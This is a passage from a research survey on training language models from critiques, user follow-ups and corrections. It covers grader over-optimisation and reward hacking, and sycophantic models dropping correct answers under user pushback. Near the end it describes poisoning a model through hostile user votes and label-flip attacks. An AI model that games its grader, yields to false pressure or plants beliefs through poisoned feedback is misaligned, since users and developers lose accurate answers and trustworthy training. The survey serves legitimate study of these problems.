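Putting complete critiques in the prompt instead of a rubric didn't solve the problem. With five examples from the expert, the grader agreed closely with the expert, but over-optimisation began even sooner. Giving the grader separate examples for each topic recovered about 35% of the gap on stories, using around 5,000 expert samples, but none of it on plans. Choosing the examples on which the grader and the expert disagreed most didn't help either, although carefully selecting questions had helped in image search and robotics.

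Fine-tuning changes the grader itself and can use thousands of critiques, while a prompt has room for only five or ten. Fine-tuning needs that many, because training on a small number of critiques made the grader agree with the expert less than before.

### Full critiques against scores alone

The most direct test of language in this work compares story graders that learned from different parts of the same expert's assessments.

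| What the grader learned from | Expert samples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques and scores | 20,000, then 10,000 per round | Recovered the whole gap |
| Critiques and scores | 3,000, then 1,500 per round | Recovered about 80% |
| Critiques without scores | 3,000, then 1,500 per round | Recovered about 80% |
| Scores without critiques | As many as in the first row | Over-optimisation within 200 steps in every round |

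The score-only grader had several times as much data as the graders that recovered 80% of the gap. Each update restored its agreement with the expert on the model's current stories, but the agreement collapsed again within a few hundred steps. So what it learned about the expert's preferences among those stories didn't carry over to the new ones that training produced.

A grader given only the verdict may link it to the wrong feature, as with the two answers about South Africa's president. A critique that identifies the real fault makes that mistake less likely.

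The scores added little once the grader had the critiques. To train without the expert's scores, Ye and Benton showed the grader a story with the expert's critique and had it write its own assessment and score. They removed any assessment that mentioned the critique, then trained the grader to produce the remaining assessments and scores from the story alone. This could suit human experts, who may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to say whether it deserves 62 or 67. But a long critique usually makes the verdict fairly clear, so the grader could still infer an approximate score.

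The comparison is limited because Ye and Benton report no share of the gap for the score-only grader, tested it only on stories, and ran each method only once or twice. The graders that learned from critiques also wrote an assessment before giving a score, while the score-only grader gave a score directly. Writing an assessment might itself make a grader harder to exploit, whatever it learned from. A fairer comparison would include a grader that writes assessments but learns only from the expert's scores.

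The result also doesn't show that critiques work better than pairwise comparisons. Comparisons could still do better, because people are often more consistent when they compare than when they score, and the same could be true of a model whose scores vary by four or five points. An expert's critique also covers the strengths and weaknesses of a whole story, whereas an ordinary correction such as "make the ending less sentimental" would teach a grader nothing about dialogue.

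### Does writing an assessment help by itself?

Two other studies offer conflicting evidence on whether the written assessment explains the difference. In *Echo-N1* (2025), training on empathetic conversation was stable with a grader that wrote out its reasoning, but a grader that produced only a number led to severe reward hacking, in which the model exploits the grader's weaknesses.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found roughly the opposite for stories. They trained graders without critiques, some to reason before picking the better of two stories and others to answer immediately. The reasoning graders were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs, but the immediate ones led to stories that a larger reference model rated higher in seven of eight matched settings.

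This suggests that reasoning alone doesn't make a grader robust, but the evidence is weak. The two groups of graders were also trained differently, and the reference model answers immediately, so it may share the preferences of graders that do the same. When a different model judged 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the immediate graders' side in 42, close to an even split. The reference model's ratings could also miss obvious faults. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated stage of training began with the same line.

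### Adding human reasons to human choices

Other experiments come closer to the missing comparison by varying only whether training also rewards graders for giving reasons that match people's. All the graders write reasons before choosing between two answers, and their training data includes people's choices.

A grader choosing between two answers has an even chance of guessing right, so a correct choice is weak evidence of good judgement. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with a flawed critique. They train a grader by giving it no points for a wrong choice, one point for a right one, and a bonus if its critique makes the same main points as a person's. A second model predicts the bonus for data without human critiques.

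Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 61.6% with choices alone to 63.4% with the bonus. The difference was larger when the researchers used the graders to train a language model. In 52% of comparisons, the judges, which were again language models, preferred the answers from the model whose grader had learned from critiques. They preferred the other model's answers in 39%, and the rest were ties.

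In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke people's explanations into separate points and multiplied the reward for a correct choice by a measure of how well the grader's reasons matched those points. This raised average accuracy on two benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9% for one grader and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a larger one. A language model trained with the larger grader scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% when the grader had learned from choices alone.

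Rewarding graders only for their choices also changed their reasons. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When graders were also rewarded for matching people's reasons, that share fell to almost zero. But rewarding the reasons alone failed, because the grader then made choices that contradicted its own reasoning.

These gains depend on how the training uses the critiques. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran earlier methods on 60,000 human choices, 12,000 of which came with critiques. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two starting models.

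| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Choices alone | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Bonus for similarity to human critiques | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The similarity bonus, from the first of the two studies by Wang and colleagues, made almost no difference here. EnGRICH uses the critiques to train a second model that lists the points a good assessment of two particular answers should cover. A checker then marks each point as covered, missing or wrong, and a grader that chose correctly receives a bonus proportional to

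$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

where $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of covered, missing and wrong points. An assessment that covers three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 0.67. If all of the grader's attempts choose the wrong answer, the system shows it which points one attempt missed or got wrong, without revealing the right choice, and lets it try again.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of critiques (0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000) while keeping the same 60,000 choices. The grader's accuracy and the quality of its critiques improved with each increase, so the human critiques contained useful information that the choices lacked.

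## Users' follow-up messages as training data

Expert critiques are expensive, but chatbot users write corrections every day for free. For example, they paste in the error message when code won't run, or complain when an answer is much longer than they wanted. To train on these messages, a developer has to work out which are feedback, what they imply about the previous answer, and whether other users would want the same change.

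### How often people correct a chatbot

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read the first 300 longer conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models. They removed offensive and non-English conversations, which left 223. Of these, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in total.

| What the user does | Cases |
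|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | 37 |
| Asks for something the answer should have included | 24 |
| Objects and explains what to fix | 18 |
| Objects without explaining | 13 |
| Approves or thanks | 9 |

Only the 18 cases in the third row are clearly corrections. A user who rephrases a request also reveals something about what they wanted, but the system has to work out what was wrong with its answer.

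The researchers then used a language model to find feedback automatically. In the conversations they had labelled by hand, it flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were right, and missed 43 of the 101 real cases. It extracted 173,859 examples from the whole collection. Given the error rate in the labelled conversations, more than half of these may not be feedback, although the researchers thought many of the mistakes were debatable.

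Training a seven-billion-parameter model on about 8,400 answers that users had apparently approved of improved it only slightly more than training it on the same number of random chats. GPT-4 preferred the first version to the original model in 78% of comparisons, and the second in 75%. The original had never been trained to chat, so most of the gain came from training on conversations at all.

### Rescoring an answer in hindsight

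Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, don't sort messages into feedback and other remarks. Their method, SDPO, takes the conversation so far ($x$), the model's answer ($y$) and whatever the user wrote next ($o$). The model then reads the conversation again with the user's next message added to the prompt, along with a note to use this future message as a guide. It doesn't write a new answer. It calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the old one, where a token is a word or part of a word. The training signal for token $i$ is

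$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before that token. If the token becomes less likely once the model has seen the follow-up, the logarithm is negative and training makes the token less likely in future. If the token becomes more likely, training reinforces it.

In the paper's example, a user writes, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model answers, "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities in this table are hypothetical.

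| Token | Probability before the follow-up | Probability after | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , (comma) | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.13 |

The comma gets most of the penalty because that is where the answer went beyond what the user asked for. After the comma, "water" is a natural next word with or without the complaint. Making the comma less likely makes stopping after "YES" more likely.

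SDPO is a form of self-distillation that uses the user's follow-up message instead of a critique. It doesn't need a reward model or a rewritten answer, and it can penalise one part of an answer while reinforcing another. But it depends on the model interpreting the complaint correctly.

### Does the ratio measure what the user wants?

Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect this signal to improve answers. They make two assumptions, which they describe as idealised. The first is that users tend to send messages that lead to a high reward:

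$$P(o \mid x, y) \propto P(o \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y, o)}$$

The second is that the model uses the follow-up as evidence about the answer, according to Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(y \mid x, o) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, P(o \mid x, y)$$

Averaged over the messages the user might send, the log-ratio for a whole answer is then

$$\mathbb{E}_o\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, o)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = r(x, y) - \log Z(x, y)$$

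Here $r(x, y)$ is the user's average reward after the answer, and $Z(x, y)$ is the average of $e^{r(x, y, o)}$ over the messages that users typically send in that conversation. If $Z$ were the same for every answer, a higher ratio would always mean a higher reward.

But $Z$ depends on the answer. Suppose a good answer is worth 3 points and a bad one 1 point, whatever the user writes next. Then $\log Z$ is also 3 for the good answer and 1 for the bad one, so the ratio is zero for both and the model learns nothing.

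The second assumption is a bigger problem, because it gives the wrong result in the paper's own example. People might well write "I said YES or NO only" after the answer "YES, water is wet," but they rarely write it after "YES", so the complaint is evidence that the model gave the wordy answer. Suppose the model gives each answer a 50% chance, and users make this complaint after 40% of the wordy answers and 1% of the short ones. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the wordy answer to 98%, so training would reinforce the mistake.

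In practice the model adjusts its answer to avoid the complaint instead of producing one likely to have provoked it, probably because the prompt includes an instruction to use the message as a guide. The model trained by Luo and colleagues behaved more as Bayes' rule predicts, giving worse answers when its prompt contained a harshly critical comment. SDPO's experiments are therefore stronger evidence for it than this derivation is.

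### Training on 14,000 real conversations

The main experiment used WildFeedback, which contains about 3% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT models. WildFeedback favours conversations in which users seem dissatisfied or ask for changes. About 14,000 of its conversations included a follow-up message, and these gave about 50,000 exchanges for training. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers, so the models in this experiment rescored another model's answers rather than their own.

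The table shows scores before and after training. AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard-v2 use a language model to judge answers, while IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
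| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |

Qwen3-4B's 8.2-point gain on AlpacaEval is much larger than any other. The researchers chose the learning rate by trying four values on that model, which may have helped it. The same model got worse on the hard prompts, which are mostly mathematics and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models interpret follow-ups less reliably.

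Training Qwen3-4B to imitate GPT's logged answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the models' improvement did not come simply from learning those answers. The choice of conversations also mattered. With the same number of random WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B scored 50.7 instead of 51.9 on AlpacaEval and 13.4 instead of 14.0 on hard prompts.

### Simulated users and changes of subject

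SDPO can also adapt a model to one person. In a first test, Qwen3-4B summarised posts for a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. The judge preferred the adapted model to the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges, and in more than 95% after 200. The adapted model matched or beat the original model with a full description of the user's tastes in its prompt. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon reversed its style.

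In a longer test, Qwen3-8B went through 1,500 exchanges with a simulated user who introduced a new preference every 500. The preferences included avoiding emojis and leaving out filler such as "Good question." The model kept following the earlier preferences as it learned new ones.

In each test, one model played the user and also judged the results, so it may have favoured answers that suited its own reading of the preferences. Relatedly, *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised models with human and simulated users, describes relying on unrepresentative simulated users as a severe risk in areas such as mental health.

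Real users often change the subject, and SDPO should learn little when they do. Kleine Buening and colleagues checked this by examining the log-ratios in example exchanges. When the user replied to a draft email with "Rewrite in a formal, professional tone", the log-ratios heavily penalized words such as "Hey" and "Quick". When the user instead replied to an email with "What is 27\*4?", the ratios were close to zero throughout.

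Some unrelated messages produced slightly positive ratios, especially for tokens the model had predicted with low confidence. SDPO can therefore treat a change of subject as mild approval, even if the user has given up on getting a good answer.

Follow-ups that add a new wish are harder to handle than those that change the subject. Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe, gets one with bacon, and then asks for a vegan version. Given the follow-up, the model is less likely to write "bacon", so SDPO penalises the word. But the original request didn't ask for a vegan recipe, and the next person who asks for a pasta recipe may want bacon.

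### Evidence that follow-ups are too noisy

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had less success using such messages in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They labelled every user message in 109 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat and found that feedback made up more than half of the messages in later turns. But users' approval was a poor guide to quality. In the LMSYS data, users often praised a model for complying with a harmful request.

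The researchers therefore concentrated on complaints. For each complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers to the original request, one based on the request alone and the other based also on the old answer and the complaint. A reward model then compared the two. In the LMSYS data, the answer that used the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model's input included the complaint, and 19% when it did not.

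Liu and colleagues also trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 new answers of each kind. They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and on 500 longer, more complex requests from WildBench.

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, without → with complaints | WildBench, without → with complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.65 → 24.47 |
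| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 48.97 → 41.47 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 27.97 → 23.38 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.66 → 31.80 |

Using the complaints helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench but hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely. In the pasta example, a model trained on a plain request for pasta paired with a vegan recipe could learn to add conditions the user never set.

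### Why the results differ

The two results can both be right because the studies compare feedback with different alternatives. Kleine Buening and colleagues compare training on follow-ups with no training and with training the model to copy the logged answers. Liu and colleagues compare it with training on fresh answers from a stronger model, which is a harder test. Many of the LMSYS complaints were about answers by Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model than GPT-4o-mini. If GPT-4o-mini would have avoided a mistake anyway, feedback about it adds nothing.

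The two studies also used different data. Kleine Buening and colleagues got their best results from a dataset chosen for its feedback, and lost much of the gain without that selection. Liu and colleagues used an automatic detector to find complaints, but in the conversations they had labelled in full, only 61% of the messages it flagged as feedback were feedback. SDPO should also be less affected by false positives, because an irrelevant message barely changes the model, whereas Liu and colleagues trained on a complete new answer each time.

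A third explanation is that the judges missed real improvements. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) is partly a reply to Liu and colleagues. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model insert errors, one at a time, into answers to 500 difficult questions. For example, it deleted the condition from a database command so that the command erased every account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then tried to improve the 2,000 faulty answers, with and without a message explaining how to fix the error. The researchers did the same with 1,000 real complaints.

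| Model improving the answer | Inserted errors fixed, without → with feedback | Real complaints resolved, without → with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% → 95.6% | 70% → 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% → 77.9% | 26% → 53% |

Less informative feedback helped too. In a smaller test with inserted errors, Qwen3-8B fixed 49% of them without feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when told how to fix it.

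Yet when a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared Gemini 3 Flash's attempts to correct inserted errors with and without feedback, it preferred the attempt without feedback in 38% of cases and the one with feedback in 27%. The rest were ties. When only the attempt with feedback had fixed the problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked it 55% of the time for inserted errors but only 34% of the time for real complaints. It did worst on problems that Gemini 3 Flash could not fix without help, which suggests that models fail to notice the same faults they fail to repair.

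The results with inserted errors are more reliable than those with real complaints. People and the automatic check largely agreed about which inserted errors had been fixed, with a kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). For real complaints, kappa was 0.24. The automatic check also tests whether an answer followed the complaint, which favours a model that has read it.

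Biased judges probably explain only part of the disagreement. The reward model used by Liu and colleagues still gave no advantage to answers based on complaints when its input included those complaints. Their training also raised scores on MT-Bench and lowered them on WildBench, though the same judge scored both. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models on the feedback, so they have not shown that a better judge would reverse the WildBench result.

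### When a remark spreads too far

Feedback can be clear and correct but still be bad training data for responses to other users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify whether each piece of real feedback should apply to all users who ask the same question. It classified 47.9% as applying to all of them. A person who checked 165 of these classifications agreed with 86% of them. So about half of the feedback concerned one user's tastes or situation, like the request for a vegan recipe.

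A model can also apply a remark too broadly within one user's own conversations. Someone who says "be more concise" about a work email may still want long emails to friends and full explanations of homework problems. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) tested this with 100 remarks meant to apply only in some situations, such as a request to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone. They found that the better a standard method followed a remark where it applied, the more it also changed answers where it didn't.

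Their remedy, C3PO, uses the remark to generate training examples on both sides of the boundary:

1. GPT-4 lists types of request for which the remark might matter. It then writes requests to which the remark applies, such as "Write a basic Queue class in Python."
2. GPT-4 also writes near misses, such as "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing collection, such as a question about the Haitian revolution.
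3. The model being trained answers all of these requests as usual. It then revises its answers to the first group to follow the remark.
4. Training teaches the model to prefer the revised answers in the first group and to keep its original answers everywhere else.

The loss has one part for each group:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{applies}) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{unrelated}) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{near misses})$$

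$L_{\text{DPO}}$ comes from direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the standard penalty for failing to reproduce a given answer. The two constants set how strongly training preserves the model's old behaviour. C3PO therefore turns one remark into many pairwise comparisons, as the robot system by Yang and colleagues did.

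Stephan and colleagues tested the methods on Mistral-7B. The first score in the table measures how much better the model follows the remark where it should, with a maximum of 1. The second measures how much its other answers change, where 0 is best. The last column averages the first score and one minus the second.

| Method | Follows the remark | Changes other answers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
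| Remark in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Remark in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Imitating revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Imitating revised answers and keeping the others | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Preference pairs alone | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

C3PO reduced unwanted changes to 0.15, from 0.50 when the remark was put in the prompt, but it also produced less of the wanted change. Training on the preference pairs alone affected answers that should have stayed the same more than the answers it was meant to improve. Across ten pairs of remarks, training the model on each remark separately and adding both sets of changes to its weights worked about as well as training on either remark alone.

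C3PO depends on GPT-4 correctly guessing when a user's remark applies. That is easy for "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", which names the situation. If the user only said "be more concise", GPT-4 would have to guess whether they meant this email, all work emails or everything, and C3PO would train the model on that guess even if it was wrong. The researchers tested only remarks with a limited scope, so the results don't show how often C3PO would apply a general remark too narrowly.

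### Keeping the inference where the user can change it

SDPO's personalisation tests could not detect this problem because each simulated user's preferences applied to every request. A model that learned to be concise everywhere would still score perfectly.

Other systems try to separate lasting preferences from passing requests. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) uses one prompt to have a model rewrite the answer that the user criticised. It uses another to list, from the user's earlier messages, up to five points about how they like the assistant to respond.

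*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) adds written guesses of this kind to SDPO. Its system, HypReflect, divides a user's history into chunks. For each chunk, it writes several hypotheses about the user's preferences and rates its confidence in them from 1 to 5. It then compares hypotheses across chunks, merges those that agree and revises those that later messages contradict. During training, the model receives the current hypotheses both with and without the user's next message.

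In a test with simulated writing feedback, plain self-distillation learned quickly but got worse in later exchanges, while HypReflect stayed more stable. By contrast, Kleine Buening and colleagues reported that self-distillation brought lasting improvement over 1,500 exchanges, though they used different models and preferences. The average differences between HypReflect and plain self-distillation were small. With Qwen3.5-9B, HypReflect beat the untrained model in 90.3% of comparisons, and plain self-distillation did so in 89.0%. In predicting users' choices of flights, HypReflect was 76.0% accurate and plain self-distillation 74.4%. Accuracy was only 46.8% when the researchers put the hypotheses in the prompt without training the model, so most of the improvement came from training.

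HypReflect tells the model not to generalise without evidence, but Hwang and colleagues did not measure how often the model applied a preference where it shouldn't. When they tested the system on new situations, it predicted hotel choices with 63.8% accuracy after training on flights, compared with 62.0% for plain self-distillation.

Models can also apply a preference too narrowly. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested whether models would extend a preference from earlier in a conversation to a new situation where the same reason applied. The models did worse on these questions than on questions about the original preference, though several improved when reminded to consider the user's preferences. The models had the preference in their context and weren't trained on it, so the result doesn't contradict Stephan and colleagues' result. But it means developers can't solve the problem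 of scope just by making every model more cautious.

A system can also show users what it has inferred and let them change it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, did this with about 900 people who made choices about moral dilemmas or films. After a choice, the system displayed statements about what the person seemed to like, such as emotionally rich films, and the person could remove a statement or change its strength. These edits improved predictions of the person's other choices. The experiments began with choices rather than corrections, and participants weren't asked where a preference should apply. But a similar display could let someone who has just said "be more concise" specify whether they mean only work emails.

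## Corrections that are false, hostile or shaped by the system

Nobody is better placed than users to say what they want, as in "I want it shorter", but their corrections can also include claims about the world, such as "The key is in the drawer", that may be false.

Many remarks combine a wish with a factual claim. One user of the robot system OLAF typed, "To pickup the tomato sauce, you should move to your left." The user wants the robot to pick up the sauce and is also claiming that the sauce is on the robot's left. If the user has confused the robot's left with their own, obeying will move the arm the wrong way.

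Most methods for learning from corrections don't account for users who are mistaken about the facts. The robot reward learner by Yang, Jun and colleagues assumes that doing what the user said would improve the motion. If a user misjudges the distance and says "stay farther from the pan", the robot therefore overestimates how much they care about distance.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests assistants that remember earlier conversations. It scores separately whether they use a remembered preference to personalise an answer and whether they avoid letting a remembered opinion settle a question of fact. It also checks whether they follow outdated memories, since people have authority over their wishes but also change them.

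### Looking in the cabinet

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, object that research on verbal corrections usually tests whether a robot can use a correction, and not whether it should trust one. Their system, GAVA, treats a correction as a hypothesis. It accepts the claim if the robot's own observations support it and rejects the claim if they contradict it. If they do neither, the system chooses between accepting, rejecting, inspecting the place in question and asking the speaker. It compares the expected cost of each:

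$$R_{\text{accept}} = (1 - \pi)\,C_{\text{false}} \qquad R_{\text{reject}} = \pi\, C_{\text{true}} \qquad R_{\text{inspect}} = C_{\text{look}} \qquad R_{\text{ask}} = C_{\text{ask}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the estimated chance that the claim is true, $C_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of accepting a false claim, and $C_{\text{true}}$ is the cost of rejecting a true one. The last two formulas assume that looking or asking always reveals whether the claim is true. The full version allows for speakers who don't know the answer or get it wrong.

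In one example, a robot has to put a saltshaker in a drawer, and a simulated user says the saltshaker is in cabinet 2. The robot has no evidence either way, so $\pi$ is 0.5. Accepting a false correction or rejecting a true one has a cost of 1, so accepting and rejecting each have an expected cost of 0.5. Asking has a cost of 0.25 and looking has a cost of 0.10, so the robot goes to the cabinet to look. The door is closed, which is no evidence about the saltshaker, so the robot opens it. It finds only a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the correction.

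The robot treats an object's absence from a place as evidence only when it has a complete list of what is in that place. Without this rule, GAVA still confirmed true corrections but never rejected a false one.

Cheng and colleagues tested GAVA in a text-only household simulation. They paired each true correction with a false one that named a different reachable place for the same object. Each was worded three ways, for a total of 972 corrections. A robot that believed every correction was right half the time, as was one that rejected every correction. GAVA was right every time, but so was a robot that always checked, because checking a cabinet in the simulation always reveals its true contents. The tests can still measure how much checking GAVA does. It used an average of 1.14 actions to check each correction in one set of games and 1.23 in the other, and it checked true corrections as much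 as false ones.

A later version was more selective about which corrections it treated as doubtful. It estimated $\pi$ from how often each kind of object had been in each place in the training games. With a penalty of 1 for each action and 6 for each wrong decision, this cut the average penalty from actions and questions by about half a unit per correction. It made four wrong decisions in one set of 340 cases and four in another of 308. A robot that used the same estimates but never looked or asked made 32 wrong decisions in the second set. The difference between GAVA and a robot that could ask but not look was within the margin of error.

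With these values, the formulas also show that a robot that can check a correction in one action should follow it without checking if it estimates that the correction is more than five-sixths likely to be true. Half of the corrections in the tests were false, probably a far larger share than people would get wrong about their own kitchens.

Every method completed every task, including blind belief, which was about as efficient as GAVA when speakers gave perfect answers. Blind belief probably succeeded because a robot that believes the saltshaker is in the cabinet goes there and finds out whether it is. But if "the pan is cool" or "you can delete that folder, it's a copy" is false, acting on it does damage. The tests involved no people, and the false corrections weren't modelled on mistakes people make.

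### Right answers abandoned

When a user contradicts a chatbot, it often cannot check the facts directly, but it can recheck its reasoning. Many models give way instead. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises early findings from 2023 and 2024 that questions like "Are you sure?" made chat models drop a correct answer on 10% to 80% of items, depending on the model and the wording. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) adds that this research traced the habit partly to human preference data. People had tended to choose the more agreeable answer, so pairwise comparisons helped to create the problem.

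Current models vary widely in how they respond to false corrections. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 200 engineering problems about the forces in trusses. It then showed them correct student solutions to the same problems, each with a message from the student insisting that the solution was wrong. The table shows results for six of the models.

| Model | Solved the problem alone | Confirmed the correct solution |
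|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |

Some of these failures happened because the model couldn't solve the problem. Among the problems each model had solved, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution 1.6% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash 50.0%.

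The student's message is a mixed correction. The student claims that the work is wrong, says that the professor and the textbook's answer key disagree with it, and asks the model not to "just tell me my work looks right". A good tutor would respect that request by going through the solution step by step, and would still conclude that it was correct. Some doubt is reasonable, because disagreement from the professor and the answer key would be real evidence if the student's account were true. Apostolakis and colleagues didn't ask the models about correct work in a neutral way, so they can't tell how many of the rejections came from the pressure and how many from a general tendency to find fault.

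A user's objection can make a model abandon a right answer or fix a wrong one. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both effects in four small open models. After each multiple-choice answer, right or wrong, the user said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write a reply of limited length before answering again.

| Model and questions | Longest reply, in tokens | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy, in points |
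|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

With room to reason, the Qwen models gained accuracy from an objection that contained no information at all. Whether a model gains depends on how often it was right to begin with. If $a$ is its first-try accuracy, $c$ the share of wrong answers it corrects and $k$ the share of right answers it abandons, the change in accuracy is

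$$\Delta = (1 - a)\,c - a\,k$$

This is positive when $a$ is below the break-even point, $c/(c + k)$. With long replies, Qwen3-4B had a first-try accuracy of 66%, below its break-even point of 76%. OLMo-2-7B started at 76.6% on the ARC questions, just above its break-even point of 74.2%, so its expected loss was larger than its expected gain.

In Lee's experiment, the user objected to every answer. Real users presumably object more often when an answer is wrong. If they are three times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one, the break-even point for Qwen3-4B rises from 76% to about 91%.

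Making a model less likely to change its answers is therefore a poor remedy. Lee did this by altering Qwen3-4B's internal activity when it had to answer without reasoning first. The strength that eliminated abandoned answers also reduced corrected answers from 13.8% to 1.5%. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for several training and prompting methods. Making models less likely to yield without evidence often made them less likely to accept real evidence too.

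A model can also maintain its position without helping the user. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) argues that models often surround a factual correction with so much agreement and hedging that the user may keep the false belief.

### Votes that change the model for everyone

An honest mistake usually affects one conversation, but a hostile user may want to change what the system does for others. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that if the developer trains on users' votes, an ordinary user could do this by writing prompts and voting on the answers, without access to the training data or the model.

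They tested this on a model with seven billion parameters, using 2,000 votes of which 10% were hostile. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the model went from choosing the false claim 5% of the time to choosing it up to 65% of the time. With a false financial story, adding 100 hostile votes to 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate from 34% to 73%. The number of hostile votes mattered more than their share, so a lot of honest feedback gave less protection than developers might expect. General ability hardly changed, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

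The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even with 5,000 hostile votes out of 10,000, it gave a false answer only 16% of the time. Unsafe coding habits were the exception and appeared in 60% of its programs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to teach it a new fact. They tested no defences, and commercial developers may have safeguards that the experiment didn't include.

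Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, did test defences, against an attacker who reverses some of the pairwise comparisons in a training set. They study a simplified model whose probabilities depend on a weighted sum of an answer's features. In that model, reversing comparison $i$ changes its contribution to a training step by exactly

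$$\beta\,\big(\psi(y_{\text{better}}) - \psi(y_{\text{worse}})\big)$$

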